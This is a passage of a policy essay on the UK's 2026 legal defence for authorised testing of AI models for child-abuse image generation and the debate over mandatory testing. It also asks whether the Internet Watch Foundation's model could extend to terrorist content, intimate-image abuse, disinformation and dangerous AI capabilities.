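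The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and the testing provisions came into force on 29 June. However, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) only gives ministers a power to create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers must then authorise particular testers. They do not appear to have made the regulations or authorised anyone. If they have not, a developer who runs these tests today faces the same legal risk as in 2025.

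The Act sets no limit on who can become a tester. Ministers have mentioned AI developers and charities, naming the IWF as an example. The Home Office could also authorise officials in its own or another department. AISI expects only "a small number of organisations" to become testers.

Authorised testers could investigate whether somebody had built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, and test whether an ordinary tool can produce it, both of which are otherwise risky. The defence could cover making and possessing illegal images during that work, and possessing a model adapted to create them. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office promised to consult experts on how to prevent leaks and protect the researchers who would have to look at the results.

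Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on the choice of testers, which the Home Office considers "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Section 111 does not require ministers to publish the testers' names. Requiring this in the regulations would be sensible, particularly if one of the testers is a charity that AI companies help to fund.

The IWF could test a public tool without the developer's help, subject to the conditions of its authorisation. It could test a model before release only if the developer agreed, because section 111 does not oblige developers to hand over unreleased models. The section also does not require them to fix the faults a tester finds or publish the results.

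Testing before release also has a technical limit. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's weights, so anyone can run and modify a copy on their own computer. AISI says checks on the original model cannot fully prevent misuse once it is released. AISI and Thorn have published a voluntary protocol that also covers websites that host models for download. The protocol lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem.

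### Should testing be compulsory?

Companies still have no legal duty to test their systems before release or to share the results, as the Internet Watch Foundation pointed out when it welcomed the new defence. On the day of the announcement, Rani Govender of the NSPCC told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and asked for developers to have a duty to use the defence.

In March 2026, Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, tried to amend the bill to make online services, including generative AI models, assess the risk that people could use them to create CSAM. She said the government had offered "permission, not obligation" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). Under her amendment, a provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Providers covered by the Online Safety Act would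 have reported to Ofcom, and others to the National Crime Agency. Penalties could have reached £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

The amendment fell short of a duty to test before release because it neither specified testing nor set a deadline before launch. Another supporter went further, arguing in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that developers should not release highly capable models "without first explicitly checking" whether they can generate CSAM. The Lords rejected the amendment on 2 March by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) voting record.

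Part of the dispute was about general-purpose models. The Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government says this offence is not aimed at AI developers whose models other people misuse. Kidron objected that a company could release a general-purpose model with poor safeguards without committing the offence. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, answered a similar point about intimate images by saying that the criminal law very rarely punishes accidents and that regulation may work better. That is a fair reason not to imprison careless developers, but it doesn't justify leaving them without a duty, and Kidron's amendment was largely regulatory.

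Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, argued in November that the defence would let companies find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). In March he argued that Kidron's duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. He also wanted the police to spend their time protecting children and arresting offenders, and he preferred a separate government amendment to bring AI chatbots under the Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the amendment would cover only chatbots, not other generative models.

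Hanson makes a good point about the police, because assessing AI companies' safety plans is an odd task for the National Crime Agency. The duplication argument is weaker because it applies only to companies that the Online Safety Act already covers, and Kidron wrote half of her amendment for companies outside the Act.

A better argument for keeping testing voluntary, at least for now, is that every successful test creates illegal material. A duty on all developers to run their own tests could spread that material across hundreds of companies, some with poor security. Until ministers authorise testers, such a duty could also require companies to do something that may be a crime. But a law could require testing and have a few authorised bodies do it on developers' behalf, much as the IWF already assesses images that its members could not safely seek out themselves.

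In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. His warning was about advanced AI in general and is less persuasive for CSAM. The Online Safety Act already imposes duties on foreign platforms concerning this material, and a company would find it embarrassing to withdraw a product because it refused to check for child abuse imagery.

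The IWF's history supports a duty over voluntary testing, since persuasion worked on well-known companies but missed the high-risk file-sharing services. If testing is voluntary, probably only careful developers will use the defence. A duty to assess the risk, with an independent test for models that generate realistic images or video, would reach more of the high-risk companies.

The Act gives ministers a separate power to impose duties through regulations about the use of AI services, including chatbots, to commit or facilitate the Online Safety Act's "priority offences", which include CSAM offences. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

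## Whether the model fits other AI harms

Several British institutions have proposed copying the IWF for other kinds of online content, but explicit proposals to copy it for AI are rare. The closest proposal covers intimate images, some of which people now make with AI.

### Who has proposed copying it

In 2008 and again in 2011, the Home Office suggested adding terrorist web pages to the IWF's URL list, according to McIntyre. Its 2015 Counter-Extremism Strategy referred only to "learning from" the IWF.

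In March 2025 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee called for a registry of intimate images shared without consent. Internet infrastructure companies would block access to the images, a system that SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) describes as "similar to the current arrangements for CSAM". In a letter to ministers that June (Women and Equalities Committee, *Government's response to WEC's NCII report*, 2025), the committee's chair, Sarah Owen, wrote that all the "levers" the IWF uses would be available to victims once there was a process for confirming that an image was abusive. The committee's proposals covered AI-made fakes as well as real photographs.

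The IWF's *Internet regulation, responsibility and safety* (2018) also offers the charity as an example, calling its experience "a valuable starting point" and drawing five lessons for regulating online content. The law should define what must be removed, and the process should be independent of government. The process should also be independent of individual companies, under a board with an independent majority. Software can sift the material, but trained people should make the final recommendation, and someone should review a sample of their decisions (5% to 15% at the IWF). The body running the process should be subject to judicial review. The body and the companies should publish annual transparency reports.

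These are sensible rules for running such a body, but only the requirement for a legal definition helps much in deciding which harms it could handle. The IWF was also writing about online content in general, years before generative AI became a public concern.

Christopher Marsden, a law professor, has made a broader case for co-regulation, first for the internet, in his book *Internet Co-Regulation* (2011), and later for uses of AI. In *Platform values and democratic elections* (2020), Marsden, Trisha Meyer and Ian Brown considered how to regulate disinformation and the AI systems that platforms use to moderate it. They preferred that companies design the mechanisms, and that a democratically legitimate regulator or legislature approve them and monitor whether they work. This supports co-regulation of AI in general, but it isn't a proposal to copy the IWF, and it gives the state a more formal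 role than the state had in the IWF's first 25 years.

### The argument for copying it

The case for copying the IWF depends on five features of its work on CSAM:

1. The content is illegal in itself, almost regardless of who holds it or why.
2. A trained person can recognise it without knowing the context.
3. The body can list each item, as a web address or a hash, so that one judgement serves every company.
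4. A few companies can act on the list and cover most users.
5. Those companies would rather pay for the body than risk prosecution or heavier regulation.

If another harm shares all five features, an industry-funded body could probably handle it in much the same way. Even CSAM does not fit perfectly, because older teenagers, new AI images and file-sharing services are difficult to deal with. A few hard cases therefore do not rule out copying the model, but copying it becomes a problem when most cases are hard.

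### Adult pornography

The IWF's remit once also included criminally obscene adult material on British servers. In 2012 it examined 3,320 adult images and judged none potentially criminal, according to Macdonald, who advised it to drop this work.

Macdonald was worried about the legal judgement involved. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, material is obscene if it tends to "deprave or corrupt" the people who see it. Police and prosecutors had long found that test awkward, and juries had become less willing to convict. A 2008 law against "extreme pornography" was narrower but still difficult to apply. It produced 78 convictions in 2012, 71 of them for images of bestiality, the one category that is easy to recognise on sight. Macdonald thought a private body with no lawyers on its staff was likely to make mistakes with the rest, and so interfere with lawful expression.

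The absence of removals is slightly less striking than it looks, because the IWF could act only on adult material hosted in the UK, and much of what people reported was probably hosted elsewhere. Even so, analysts spent time on these reports without getting anything removed. By mid-2017 the IWF had given up its roles in adult material and hate speech, both of which it had taken on reluctantly, according to McIntyre.

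The IWF has also relied on something missing from the five features: nearly everyone agrees that the material it blocks should be blocked. McIntyre describes how the IWF kept cartoons and other non-photographic sexual images of children off its URL list, although they can be illegal in Britain, because it feared that they would flood the blocking system and weaken public support for it. Macdonald doubted that any such consensus existed for adult pornography.

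### Terrorist material

The IWF resisted the Home Office's idea of adding terrorist pages to its list. It feared damage to its reputation and extra costs, either of which could have harmed its work on child protection. The government and the police developed their own versions of the list instead.

Police chiefs established the Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit in 2010. Like the IWF, it takes anonymous reports from the public and asks companies to remove material. It sent 1,527 requests in 2010 and 2011 combined, and 121,151 in 2016. The Terrorism Act 2006 allows the police to serve formal notices, but McIntyre reports that they had never done so. The Home Office preferred companies to remove material voluntarily and held the formal power in reserve.

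Google told MPs that only 80% of the unit's requests about YouTube were accurate. It had rejected the other 20% because the videos broke neither the law nor YouTube's own rules. McIntyre suggests that the police or YouTube were making inconsistent decisions, or that the judgement was too subjective. Either way, a specialist police unit and a large company often disagreed about the same video, which seldom happens with CSAM involving young children.

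The government also started a confidential blocklist of terrorist pages hosted abroad. The police selected the pages, and prosecutors checked at least some of them. Makers of filtering software then blocked the pages under contracts that required secrecy. The list held about 1,000 addresses in 2013. The four largest internet providers agreed in 2014 to adopt it, but only for customers who had parental filters switched on. The share of subscribers with filters on ranged from 6% at BT to between 30% and 40% at Sky.

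Officials had to judge from context whether a page was aimed mainly at extremists. They might block a video on an extremist forum but not the same video on a news site. McIntyre argues that the government should not make such complicated decisions in secret, without telling the site or allowing an appeal. This is a strong objection. The IWF's list is secret too, but the IWF has an appeal process and outside inspectors, and it deals with material whose legality rarely depends on who is showing it.

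The Internet Watch Foundation's *The IWF's self-regulatory model is working* (2018) attributes the charity's success to a clear legal framework, which it says does not exist for terrorism, extremism or modern slavery. That overstates the difference, because Parliament has created several terrorism offences. The law on CSAM is easier to apply, though, because an analyst can usually tell whether an image is illegal by looking at it.

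Hash matching has transferred better than blocking. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of the worst terrorist images and videos they had removed. Each company chose what to contribute under its own policies and decided for itself whether to remove a match. This was a reasonable adaptation, because a hash can show that two videos are the same but not whether the person posting one is a recruiter or a journalist. Ofcom's November 2026 codes, once in force, will recommend hash matching for terrorist material but will not create an equivalent of the IWF to assess it.

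### Intimate-image abuse

Intimate-image abuse means sharing, or threatening to share, sexual images of a person, including AI-made fakes, without their consent. It resembles CSAM in some respects, because the harm is serious, the same picture can spread across many sites, and a hash can identify copies.

The difficulty with intimate images of adults is consent, which hardly ever matters in assessing CSAM. Suppose a woman sends an intimate photograph to her boyfriend, who posts it on a public website after they separate. The posted file may be identical to the one on her phone, with the same hash, but only the posting is a crime. An analyst who saw the picture could not tell whether she had agreed to its publication. With an AI fake, the analyst might be able to tell that software made the picture, but not whether the person in it had agreed.

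In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), Sam Millar, an assistant chief constable, told MPs that the police could use the CSAM takedown process for these images if they had the legal power, but that "the actual image is not unlawful". Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, said in the same session that the person who first posts an image may commit an offence, while somebody who passes it on without thinking may not. On a narrow reading of the Online Safety Act, the same picture could therefore be illegal content in one post but not in another. Woods suggested amending the Act so that an image, once found illegal, stays illegal wherever it appears.

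The committee's registry was meant to get around this problem. A civil court would decide that an image was abusive and order its inclusion, and companies could then block it much as they block CSAM. Clare McGlynn, a law professor, had told the MPs that some Canadian provinces let victims apply online for a quick and inexpensive order. The committee also wanted to make possessing these images an offence, so that infrastructure companies would take seriously any requests to block them. The main target was the roughly 10% of material that stays online, which according to SCL is always on overseas sites.

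The government replied on 20 May 2025, and its reply is published in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025). The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown* reports that ministers rejected the possession offence, the fast civil process and compulsory blocking by infrastructure companies. SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse* counts 14 of the committee's 19 recommendations as rejected in whole or part. SWGfL, formerly the South West Grid for Learning, has an interest because it runs StopNCII, the leading hash database for these images.

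According to Owen's letter, among the government's reasons were that civil law was unlikely to deter offenders better than criminal law and that the evidence from British Columbia's civil scheme was too thin. Owen answered that the main purpose of a civil process was to get images removed. She is right that deterrence does little for somebody whose picture is already online. The doubt about British Columbia is more reasonable, but it is a better reason to run a British trial than to do nothing.

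A year later Ofcom adopted part of the idea in a different form, announcing in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) that its codes would recommend hash matching for intimate images, using a database at least as good as StopNCII. The measure covers large services with a medium or high risk of this abuse. It also covers high-risk services that specialise in pornography or file-sharing, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK.

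An adult who fears somebody will post a picture of her can use StopNCII to compute its hash on her phone. The picture never leaves the phone, and participating platforms receive only the hash. No analyst has checked it, so Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) calls it an "unverified hash". The first time it matches an upload, the platform should review the uploaded picture. The platform may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. If it decides the original picture was not abusive, it should take reasonable steps to get the hash removed from the database.

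Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more human review when hashes are unverified, because false matches are more likely. It lists checking whether a picture is intimate as one purpose of that review. A reviewer would therefore catch somebody who submitted a politician's holiday photograph, but might not catch one who submitted a performer's lawful work out of spite. The platform largely has to trust the person who made the hash about consent. That risk seems acceptable, since a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake more easily than a victim can undo the circulation of an intimate one.

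The method still depends on victims knowing about the images. Survivors made this objection in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. Ofcom replied that a victim would now need to report an image only once. This helps a victim who has the picture, but it helps less if she has never seen the fakes of her that are circulating. Each new fake also needs its own hash. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) presents the measure as one of several, alongside a ban on "nudification" tools and a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images.

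The hash-matching measure took effect on 30 September 2026. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. It is too early to say how much abuse this has prevented, but Ofcom has extended hash matching to a harm that analysts cannot recognise by sight. Victims supply the information that analysts lack, and Ofcom presses companies to act. Ofcom has not provided the blocking registry that the committee wanted for sites that refuse to cooperate.

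### Harms with nothing to list

False information is a much worse fit for the model. Most of it is legal, and judging it usually requires outside facts, which can change within days. A list could include a particular fake video, but it wouldn't catch the same claim restated in new words. An industry body could still set standards for labelling or correcting false claims, which is closer to what Marsden and his colleagues had in mind, but that would be a different job from the IWF's.

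Dangerous capabilities are even harder to list. If testers found that a model could give useful help with building a weapon, they could compute a hash of its files. But the hash would change if someone modified the model slightly, and it would not identify another model with the same ability. The danger depends on what a system can do under many different instructions, so someone has to keep testing it.

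Two of the IWF's conditions do hold for other AI harms. A small number of companies develop the most advanced models, and they might well pay for a common body to avoid stricter regulation. This probably explains much of the IWF model's appeal for AI. But the companies' agreement to pay would not settle what the body should look for.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, is a closer precedent for this kind of harm, and some people have proposed it as a model for an AI body. Like the IWF, FINRA is private and its members pay for it, but US law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. It writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

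FINRA supervises how firms behave over time, which suits AI development better than a list of forbidden items. Compulsory membership would also cover companies that ignore voluntary schemes. But FINRA works under a strong public regulator and applies detailed rules that took decades to develop. An AI body funded the same way but without either would have little of FINRA's authority.

The United States has begun with a weaker arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which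 standards to apply.

Auditors can examine a company's whole testing process, which is impossible with lists like the IWF's, but their independence is more doubtful than the IWF's. The IWF receives fees from more than 200 members, so no single company can easily dismiss it over an unwelcome decision. An auditor hired by one company has more to lose by criticising it. A common fund, with an independent board choosing the auditors, would borrow a useful part of the IWF's structure without treating dangerous capabilities like illegal images.

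### The IWF's changing view of regulation

In January 2018 the Internet Watch Foundation said it was "nonsense" to think that a conventional national legal process could manage harmful content online. Later that month it defended self-regulation, citing the fall in Britain's share of known CSAM as "clear evidence" that the approach was working and urging other countries to copy it. It also said it was a myth that greater government regulation would make the problem disappear.

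A year later, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had changed its language. *IWF's position statement on regulation of the internet* (2019) calls the foundation's approach "co-regulatory" and accepts that regulating harmful content is important. The IWF's chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, wanted the government to define the outcomes it sought and to develop rules with the industry. She warned that "knee-jerk regulation" might harm victims and undo existing work.

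The IWF now campaigns for binding law, including law on AI. On its *Policy work* page, it says it aims to shape legislation and regulation, and it credits an IWF campaign when welcoming the British ban on nudification apps in December 2025. In 2026 it pressed the EU to legislate on child sexual abuse and to act on AI-generated images. In a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport that November, a minister complained that the online world had been "left to police itself for too long", and the IWF's head of policy welcomed "stronger detection duties".

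This considerable change counts against the IWF's 2018 claim that self-regulation was enough, as does the record of the file-sharing services. The charity's support for regulation is partly self-interested, since a duty to detect CSAM gives companies a reason to use its lists. But its earlier defence of self-regulation suited the companies that funded it.

The change does much less to weaken the case for an independent body that assesses material and supplies a shared list, because companies under a legal duty still need somebody to make those assessments. For AI harms that analysts can identify and list, the IWF's experience supports creating such a body alongside a regulator. It gives little reason to delay legislation to see whether companies will cooperate voluntarily.
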